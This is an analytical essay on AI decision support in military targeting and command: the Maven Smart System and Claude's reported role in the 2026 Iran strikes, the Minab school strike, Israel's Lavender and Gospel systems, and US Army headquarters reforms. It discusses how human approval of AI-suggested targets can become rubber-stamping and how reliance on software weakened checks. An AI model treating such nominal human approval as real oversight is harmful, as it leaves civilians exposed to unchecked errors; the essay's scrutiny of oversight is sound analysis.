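Command layers help more when there is no outside deadline. If an enemy shoots down a drone and a division commander wants to retaliate, waiting overnight for corps approval may give tempers time to cool or someone time to discover that the drone had crossed the border. An armed force could get the same delay without the corps by requiring a waiting period and a second signature for any attack that might widen a war, except in immediate self-defence. Routine orders and missile defence would remain as fast as before. But the rule would be easier to waive in a crisis than a headquarters is to bypass, so its value would depend on who could waive it.

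## What AI decision support has done in exercises and war

The Maven Smart System is the American armed forces' main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. Palantir built it for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. The US Army developed it in exercises, and American forces relied on it when they and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

### From detection to strike

Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an earlier version. Put together, the two accounts suggest that a rocket launcher filmed by a drone would go through roughly these steps:

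| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around the possible launcher | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Select | Shows other reports, friendly forces and civilians nearby | Officers decide whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is |
| Match | Ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | An officer picks one |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
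| Strike | Sends the order | A unit fires |
| Assess | Collects images of the damage | An analyst judges whether the strike worked |

People validate, choose and approve, but mostly from what the software shows them. An analyst can reject a box the software has drawn around a harmless lorry, but she is much less likely to find a launcher it left unmarked, because the software is meant to spare her from watching all the footage.

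The approval step also varies between headquarters. In public demonstrations, one user selects a detected target, compares weapons and orders the strike from the same screen. The headquarters' rules, not the software, determine whether a commander must approve the strike first. Army doctrine, as Global Security Review summarises it, leaves final approval of targeting to commanders.

Much of the time Maven saves seems to come from collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. On those figures, if software cut the collecting time by 90% and the analysis still took three minutes, a 100-minute job would take 12.7 minutes, almost eight times faster. Targeting could therefore become much faster without anyone thinking less, though Cukor's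 percentages are a rough recollection by someone with a stake in the programme.

Maven has used Anthropic's Claude to let analysts query data in ordinary language and to help them develop courses of action. An anonymous official told Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, the 100-minute job now takes two minutes. Eliminating the time spent collecting data would only cut it to three minutes, so at least one more minute would have to be cut from the analysis.

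### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence that AI lets fewer people do staff work comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven, could match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

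These numbers probably cover different groups of people. The 20 are the people in the cell, while "benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 include people elsewhere who supported the cell in 2003. A comparable count for the corps would add everyone who supplied its satellite images and kept its software running. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven, and Probasco's interviewees suggested it could be as many as 70. If, say, 200 of the 2,000 worked in the 2003 cell itself, the cell shrank by a factor of ten rather than a hundred.

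The two cells also worked in different conditions. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was running Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The two sentences that make the comparison do not define "performance" or give the number of targets either cell handled. Probasco had good reason to leave out details because American forces were using the system, but outsiders cannot check the result.

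Later accounts have made the claim larger. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's report, later wrote that 20 people had accomplished what in 2003 "had required a team of 2,000". A commentator in the Star-Telegram then wrote that a staff of roughly 20 had produced the targets for the first day of the Iran war, apparently applying the exercise figure to a campaign that involved far more people.

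Even a tenfold saving would be large, and it is the best support so far for the claim that AI reduces the number of people needed for staff work. But the Army reduced only one part of one staff, which is not evidence for removing a command layer. The 18th Airborne Corps kept its commander and headquarters, and strike requests still went through the chain of command.

CSET expects similar savings in ammunition supply and in planning daily air sorties, which now takes 72 hours. In both cases it found that the main obstacle was getting the data, because units keep much of it in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets. Somebody has to convert that data into a form the software can use, as the company behind the winning tool in DASH-3 had to.

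### Forty-five seconds a target

Manson also reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that a targeting officer, who described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept," could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is an average of 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

Some of the 75 seconds he saved had probably been spent finding the right image, and cutting that time does no harm. He seems to have been approving the software's identifications. Forty-five seconds can be plenty to check whether an object the software marked is a tank, but it is much too short to judge whether destroying the tank justifies the danger to civilians nearby. The identifications needed checking at the time because, according to Manson, Maven recognised a tank correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for people in the corps, and its score could drop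 below 30% in snow. Current models are probably much better.

Army leaders wanted to go further. Probasco reports that they aimed to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. Split among 20 people, that is 50 decisions an hour each, or 72 seconds per decision if they do nothing else. The officer in Manson's article could keep up with that pace, but his commander might not. If one target in 50 carried enough risk to need her approval, she would receive 20 an hour and have three minutes for each, all day. The general who took over her brigades' approvals in the earlier example also had three minutes for each decision, but made only 40 a day.

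### A thousand targets in a day

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the system existed. According to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the total reached 13,000 after a month, or about 430 a day.

The 86 seconds does not measure how long an officer had to decide, because planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before, and different officers can approve strikes at the same time. The rate also depended on having enough missiles and aircraft ready. It is good evidence that Maven could keep up with a very large campaign, but weaker evidence of how much the software contributed to it.

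Accounts of Claude's contribution differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The other tasks that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, attributed to Maven cover most of what a targeting staff does. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports him saying that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

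Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, said on 11 March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he did not have detailed enough information to say whether a person always approved the strikes.

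No published evidence seems to contradict Cooper, but his statement would be true whether a commander studied each target for an hour or quickly approved a list of 200.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

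The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong, although the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Video shows a Tomahawk missile striking the naval base next door on the same day, and Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. The school had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since about 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website.

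In March, officials familiar with a preliminary military inquiry blamed the school strike on old data in the Defense Intelligence Agency's files, which still listed the site as a military target. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a similar account from its sources. It adds that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite photos would have had little reason to doubt the listing.

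Later reports gave more reason to include the software in explanations of the strike. In July, three sources told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts (The New Arab, 2026, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who blamed bad intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). The newsletter's headline overstates the finding, since AI was one of several causes.

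*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese-language summary of the American report, states that an intelligence analyst had noticed the school as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. It also reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

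If both accounts are right, some officers dismissed warnings while others assumed that no warning meant no problem. The accounts may also describe different software or different stages of the work. In either case, people kept their authority to approve the strike but lacked or ignored the crucial fact. A second or third headquarters would have helped only if it had checked a source other than that database.

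The strike is weak evidence that targeting needs to be fast, because the building at Minab had stood there for years, whereas a launcher may drive away within minutes. If an analyst needed two hours to compare old and new images of a site, checking 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours, a week's work for 50 analysts, and they could have done it before the war. The cuts had reduced the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, whose job was to prevent this kind of mistake. An armed force that uses AI to reduce its staffs could easily remove the people who do such checks, because on most days they find nothing.

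The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners picked the wrong building and their databases still listed the embassy at an old address. Maven may therefore have added little to the risk of error for any one target, but helped forces strike so many targets that a small share of outdated entries led them to hit many wrong buildings. If 1% of entries are out of date, a force would hit about one wrong site in 100 strikes and ten in 1,000.

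The public does not know who approved the strike, how long that person looked at it, or whether anyone had refused other targets that day. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, but this was his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry. Maven's role is also unclear. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg found Maven had recommended the site, which could mean that the software proposed it or only ranked an entry already on file.

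In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Congress was pressing the Pentagon to publish its inquiry. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would be withheld at least until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

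### Approval without control

On 16 September, three days before Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing listed in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass laws. The hearing's five witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which both campaign for limits on military AI, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

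The commission also put on record a joint statement from June by more than 200 organisations and advocates. According to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), they argued that a human in the loop could end up "rubber-stamping" killing at great speed, and called for an immediate halt to the use of AI throughout the process of finding and striking targets.

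The Minab strike supports the warning about approval but does not clearly support the proposed ban. The officer who approved the strike would have needed a recent photograph or the analyst's note, and software is good at finding both if someone connects it to the right files. A ban would have left the old database in place, though it would also have slowed the campaign and perhaps given someone time to check.

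David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that "the critical distinction" is whether AI supports the sequence from detection to strike or controls it. Formally, Maven only supports it. But staff who expect the software to catch outdated data rely on it for a job it may not have been designed to do, and the organisation chart will not show that reliance.

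### Israel's systems in Gaza

The most specific claims about how little time people spend on machine recommendations come from Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) discusses three Israeli systems. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, according to press reports, rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group, and Where's Daddy? alerts officers when a man marked as a target enters his family home.

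In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in a *+972 Magazine* article that the Lantos commission later put on record. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then approved the system for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

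At twenty seconds per target, one person could review 180 targets an hour, more than twice the pace of Manson's targeting officer, and all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Although it keeps a human in the loop, a check of the target's sex would catch hardly any of these errors, because a civilian man wrongly marked as a militant would pass it.

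The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own orders.

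Some of the story is on the public record. The army announced in November 2023 that it used the Gospel to produce targets quickly. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, had said earlier that year that a machine produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war and that forces attacked about half of them. Before that, he said, the army used to find 50 a year. In its reply, the military also confirmed that Lavender exists, at least as a database. Nobody outside the military can confirm the 20 seconds, the 10% or the number of bombings that followed from the list. *The Guardian* published the same officers' accounts, but it got them through Abraham, so its article is not independent confirmation.

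The denial and the testimony can both be true. Regulations may well require an independent examination of every target, even if a tired officer with a long list spends 20 seconds on each. The officers who spoke to Abraham may also have served in units that were less careful than most.

Their account seems to conflict with the large experiments in *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli military personnel tended to distrust a machine's advice. But participants in an experiment decide for themselves how far to trust the software, whereas Abraham's sources, like the Patriot crews in 2003, were following a procedure. They said the army had told them to accept Lavender's list without asking how the machine had produced it.

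None of these reports mentions Israel closing a headquarters because of its software. If the testimony is accurate, the army shortened the review and left the chain of command unchanged.

### Targets and results

Most people who describe these systems in detail have a stake in them. CSIS relied partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which sells Maven. Commanders want to look fast and careful, campaigners look for failures, and anonymous officers may want to justify themselves or blame a colleague. Their statements carry more weight when they go against their interests, as when Pentagon officials admitted that old data had probably led their own forces to a school.

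An armed force may sometimes not know what its own software did. When asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it was impossible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. Without records of whether AI was used, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes that began with a machine's suggestion and strikes that did not.

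There was also no Iran campaign without Maven to compare this one with. The tenfold increase compares 2026 with an earlier period, when the forces, weapons and enemy were different. Central Command could make a better comparison within the campaign by taking the targets Maven suggested and those analysts found by themselves, and counting how many in each group turned out to be wrong. It could also publish how often commanders refused a recommendation. A refusal rate of zero over thousands of targets would be hard to reconcile with real human judgement, though a low rate might simply mean that the staff had already removed the bad targets.

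Even an accurate count of targets doesn't show whether hitting them achieved anything. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. Feldstein told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Before the first target appeared on a screen, the president and his senior commanders had to judge whether 13,000 strikes would make Iran give in, and better software could not have settled that question for them.

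## How armed forces are reorganising headquarters around AI

No army appears to have abolished a fighting layer, such as the brigade or the division, because of AI. Since 2025 the US Army has ordered cuts to its staff, merged several senior commands and begun installing new software in the remaining headquarters. Most other armies have published much less about their plans.

### What the US Army cut and merged

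On 30 April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to shrink, merge or close headquarters he considered redundant. Collins (2025) reports in *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force* that he also wanted AI-driven command and control by 2027 at division, corps and theatre headquarters. A theatre headquarters runs the Army's forces across a region such as the Pacific. The AI part of the order does not remove any of these three layers.

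The Army's secretary and its chief of staff announced their response, the Army Transformation Initiative, the next day. Driscoll and George (2025), in *Letter to the Force*, promised to eliminate 1,000 staff posts at the Army's own headquarters and to reduce the number of generals, though they did not say by how many. These are the main changes to headquarters since then:

| Headquarters | Change | Effect on corps, divisions and brigades |
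|---|---|---|
| Army headquarters | 1,000 staff posts to go | None directly |
| Training and Doctrine Command, Army Futures Command | Merged in October 2025 | None directly |
| Forces Command, Army North, Army South | Merged into Western Hemisphere Command in December 2025 | Two corps moved under other commands |
| 1st Information Operations Command | Closed in May 2025, with regional detachments to replace it | None directly |

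The two mergers reduced five senior commands to two, but none of the five was a corps, division or brigade. Sampson (2025) reports in *Army stands up Western Hemisphere Command in major force restructure* that the Army put I Corps under its Pacific command and III Corps under its command for Europe and Africa, and moved the 4th Infantry Division to I Corps. A brigade commander in that division still answers to a division commander, who answers to a corps.

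The Army's cuts are weak evidence that AI lets fewer people do staff work. Driscoll and George did not claim that AI had made the cuts possible. Their letter lists AI among the new equipment and deals with the cuts separately, and Driscoll told reporters that the Army was getting rid of "bloat". The Army also ordered the cuts about two years before the AI was due. The software may still help the remaining staff cope later.

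Outsiders will find it hard to judge the results. The Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2025) notes that many of Hegseth's instructions had no completion date, and it lists the Army's measures of success among the issues Congress might raise. It also describes a 2018 plan, drawn up with Russia and China in mind, that changed little at brigade level and below but added a corps headquarters. Only a few years later, the Army began looking for headquarters to close.

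New technology has also led to new headquarters. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star general or admiral will lead. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Army's acting secretary ordered a matching Army command for autonomous systems a day later. The Army is converting an existing headquarters for this purpose (Myers, 2026, *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*), so its number of headquarters may not rise. But the four-star command above it is new, and the Army had closed its previous "futures" command only a year earlier.

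Armies may still make larger changes later. When Thomas White proposed abolishing the division in 2001, he expected the change to take ten to fifteen years. An army would be reckless to close its brigades before the software had worked reliably for some time, so the lack of closures by late 2026 is weak evidence of whether armies will have closed any by 2035.

### Next Generation Command and Control

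The Army's main new system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), will replace 13 older ones. It has four parts: communications links, computers, a shared store of data, and the applications that soldiers use, some of which run on AI. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's senior adviser on networks, said in August 2025 that commanders suffered from "data overload" and that AI should help them decide. *Army senior leader outlines data-driven transformation for warfighting superiority* (Collins, 2025) reports that Rey wanted soldiers to have the links and computers by spring 2028.

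The largest trial so far took place in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, when the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 against an opposing force for ten days. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said about 8,900 people took part. In AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*, he reports that one leader, apparently on the opposing side, faced a 60% increase in the volume of artillery and other fire. The division took less than four minutes to process each target.

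Ellis had spent ten months developing the system, and he gave no processing time for the old equipment. A 60% increase in firing also may not produce 60% more hits. He partly credits the improvement to the division headquarters, which managed the flow of fire for its brigades, so the force improved while keeping both command layers and using the upper one more.

DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), by a reporter who spent four days at the trial, reports that equipment overheated and lost its connection fairly often, and that some applications lacked data soldiers needed. Soldiers kept some antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Prototypes often have such faults, and the Army says it will drop equipment that does not work. But a division that had already closed its brigade headquarters would have had fewer people to take over when equipment failed.

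Joe Welch, the Army official in charge of buying the system, told reporters that it is easier to supply higher headquarters with data and applications than to supply lower units with radios and small computers. Generals may therefore have better software than their battalion commanders for several years. That would increase the temptation to direct battalions from above and make it harder for battalions to take over a brigade's work.

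The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) says NGC2 will serve "every echelon from Soldier to Corps". The general who directed the trial added that technology speeds up decisions "but does not change how we fight". *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps is so far receiving only the links and computers, and will get the data and applications later. I Corps was due to receive all four parts, starting with software in October. In *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026), the commander responsible for the rollout says the pace now depends on money. Some headquarters could therefore miss Hegseth's 2027 deadline even if the software is ready.

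### The 72-hour air plan

Missing data also slows down work that looks easy to automate. American planners normally need 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day of air strikes:

| Hours before the flying day begins | Work |
|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into priorities |
| 60 to 36 | Develop and rank targets |
| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons and assign aircraft, crews and tankers |
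| 18 to 12 | Write and send the orders |

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET study of air planning and ammunition supply, says that software could speed up every step of air planning after the guidance, and that these steps take 60 of the 72 hours. That figure seems to come from adding 24, 30 and 6 hours, but the first two periods overlap by 12 hours, so the steps take 48 hours of elapsed time. Even if software did all of them instantly, 24 hours would remain, including the last 12, when squadrons already have their orders.

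The likely saving is smaller because people would still review the plan. Assigning aircraft to targets now takes 12 to 18 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think this could fall to a few hours, mostly spent on review. The plan would also be easier to change. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of them saw General Tommy Franks grow frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit about two dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. Reassigning one aircraft affects its tanker, its escort and the mission it was going to fly, and people cannot rework all of that overnight for dozens of targets.

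Delivery companies such as FedEx and UPS solve similar scheduling problems every day, so the mathematics is not new. Unlike the Air Force, they have current information about their own vehicles and workers. Suppose a target needs four missiles of a particular type, and a squadron has two free pilots and two free jets that can each carry two. The software cannot assign them without data on whether both pilots are qualified to fire that missile. If the squadron keeps this data in its own files, someone has to ask the squadron for it.

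Ammunition supply has the same problem. Artillery units report how many shells they have and how many they expect to need over the next three days, but these reports are notoriously incomplete and inaccurate. Supply officers check them, find out what the depots hold, write an order and look for trucks and a safe road. Maven already contains the planned targets, so it could forecast how many shells each unit will fire. If it also had live figures for stocks and trucks, it could keep an up-to-date order ready for a commander to approve.

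This would spare headquarters between the guns and the depot much of the work of compiling reports, which is a good reason to reduce their supply staffs. It is a weaker reason to abolish the headquarters, because a commander would still have to decide which brigade goes short of shells.

The tools in the study do not exist yet, so the savings are estimates. They rest partly on evidence from delivery companies, which do not operate under attack, and partly on the disputed comparison between 20 people and 2,000. The finding about data is more solid because the problem is long-standing. A Pentagon review called for common data standards about twenty years ago, and Hegseth again ordered the services to open up their data in January 2026. Units hesitate to share data partly because others may misread their figures or find mistakes in them, and closing a brigade or an air headquarters would not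 remove that reluctance.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that speeding up a process rarely helps much unless the organisation changes who decides, who checks and who oversees. That supports reorganising headquarters, but not necessarily removing any. They warn that leaders impressed by fast software may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement still needs.

### Paperwork at the Pentagon

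The 1,000 posts the Army wants to cut are at its top headquarters, where most of the work is paperwork. Samuel Canter, who has been an action officer at the White House, at the Pentagon and in the intelligence community, describes that work in *Automating the Action Officer* (*War on the Rocks*, 2026). Action officers write papers, make charts, give briefings and get other offices to agree. Canter says their duties are essentially the same as in 1956. A task arrives, someone assigns it, an officer analyses it and produces a paper or briefing, and someone follows up until it is complete.

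Canter is confident that AI could do much of this and thinks it dangerous not to try. He also warns that with too much automation, staff may lose the habit of thinking critically and nobody may be clearly accountable for the result. Uneven automation creates a backlog if one office can produce a paper in an hour but the office that has to agree to it still needs a week.

Faster writing may make little difference. In an invented example, an officer spends three days on a paper, and six offices then approve it one after another, taking two days each, for a total of 15 days. If AI writes the paper in an hour, the total falls to just over 12 days. If the officer writes it without AI but all six offices review it at the same time, the total is five days. The Pentagon could make that change without dropping any approvals, although the officer would have to reconcile six sets of comments at once.

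AI may even lengthen the queue for approval by making papers easier to write, so that offices send one another more of them. Cutting posts while keeping every approval would then leave fewer people to read more papers. Canter's account is one officer's view and includes no measurements, but the Army could easily collect some by recording how long papers take to write and how long they wait for approval.

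### Small enough to survive

The strongest reason to shrink a field headquarters is to make it harder for an enemy to find. A large command post has many vehicles, generators and radios, which drones and signal detectors can find. *Army units must trim command posts, add drones to survive* (South, 2024) reports that the US Army was testing smaller command posts by February 2024. In Ukraine even a faint signal can bring an attack within minutes, Lawrence writes. The commander of an American signal battalion told the Army that he wanted equipment light enough to "move before the enemy is able to detect where we are".

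DefenseScoop found that some of the 4th Infantry Division's command posts had become smaller and more mobile, a change the Army had wanted for more than a decade. Software helps because staff officers who share a digital map do not all have to sit in the same tent. AI could help further if it let five people do the work of ten, but the Army originally wanted smaller command posts because they are easier to hide.

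Splitting a headquarters into smaller posts can make losses more frequent but much less serious. Suppose a single large command post has a 30% chance of being hit on a given day, and splitting it into five small posts reduces the chance to 10% for each. If the risks are independent, the headquarters has a 41% chance of losing at least one post that day, but only a one in 100,000 chance of losing all five.

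Dispersal works only if the other four posts can do the lost post's job. If everyone who plans artillery fire is in one place, the division still has a 10% chance each day of losing them. It needs a second artillery team elsewhere, and probably a second set of data. The need for such duplication limits how far an army can cut its staff.

The danger to command posts is a reason to keep headquarters small at every level, but it does not mean there should be fewer levels. With fewer headquarters, each one directs more units, so the enemy gains more by destroying it.

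### When the link fails

Smaller, scattered command posts rely more on their communications links, and an enemy will try to jam those links. A battalion could lose contact at once with its division and with software running on distant computers. A nearby intermediate commander with the authority and staff to act alone provides some protection if this happens.

The simplified division of 64 companies illustrates how an extra layer of headquarters helps when the division headquarters is lost. With three layers, and each headquarters commanding four units, the loss leaves four brigade commanders who can each coordinate 16 companies. With two layers, and each headquarters commanding eight units, it leaves eight battalion commanders with eight companies each. The division without brigades is split into twice as many separate groups, and nobody can move a reserve from one to another.

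Keeping the brigade in case the division can't be reached delays every order. The delay is roughly 36 minutes, which is what the army in the earlier example saved by abolishing one headquarters once it had planning software. That seems acceptable for an attack planned overnight but serious when shooting at a moving launcher. The army could avoid the delay in urgent cases by letting battalions fire without asking the brigade.

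A simpler safeguard would be for the division to name one battalion commander in each group to take charge if communications fail. But that commander would still have to run their own battalion, with a staff that had never coordinated four. NGC2 also reduces the risk of losing communications because it can switch between satellites, ground radio and private 5G networks, so an enemy would have to block several at once.

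A brigade is a useful backup only if it can work alone. It needs its own copy of the data, software that runs without a distant server, and officers who regularly plan without software. If the connection failed, a brigade staff reduced to a few people reading the division's screen would lose information at the same time as its battalions. Ukraine, whose forces face constant jamming, has chosen to build permanent corps rather than rely on its networks alone.

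### Britain and Australia

Britain has likewise bought software without abolishing a layer of fighting command. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a digital network linking sensors to weapons by 2027, and kept the commitment to provide NATO with a corps headquarters and two divisions. In April 2025 Britain had given the Chief of the Defence Staff formal command over the heads of the army, navy and air force for the first time, which strengthened the top of the chain of command.

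The most detailed account for Australia describes an imagined future rather than an actual reform. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, describes a battlegroup of 600 to 1,200 soldiers whose commander has an AI adviser. The software has learned the commander's habits and weak spots over years of training together. It tests courses of action thousands of times, simulates the enemy and warns when the commander is too tired to think clearly. The commander remains responsible for every decision.

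A battlegroup headquarters has only ten to fifteen staff, and fewer are awake at any one time. Using AI to halve the staff would free five to seven people, far fewer than at a division. Power is also scarce in an armoured vehicle, and a data link to a distant computer could reveal the commander's position to the enemy. According to the article, commanders who rely on an AI adviser would lose some of their own skill and discover the loss when the adviser stopped working. Recommendations posted below the article include AI tools that work offline and data specialists in field units as well as in Canberra.

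The AI adviser might also reduce the staff's influence without changing the commander's authority. A commander may have used the software for years but worked with her intelligence officer, a young captain, for only a few weeks. If the captain's prediction of where the enemy will attack differs from the software's, the commander will probably believe the software. After a few such disagreements, the captain may stop objecting. The headquarters would then have lost an independent check, even though it had not cut any posts.

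If the commander is killed, the next officer in line must decide whether to keep an AI adviser shaped by their predecessor. The article warns that a new commander who defers to the software by instinct would effectively leave it in command. An army could reduce that risk by training deputies with the same software and having them run some exercises without it.
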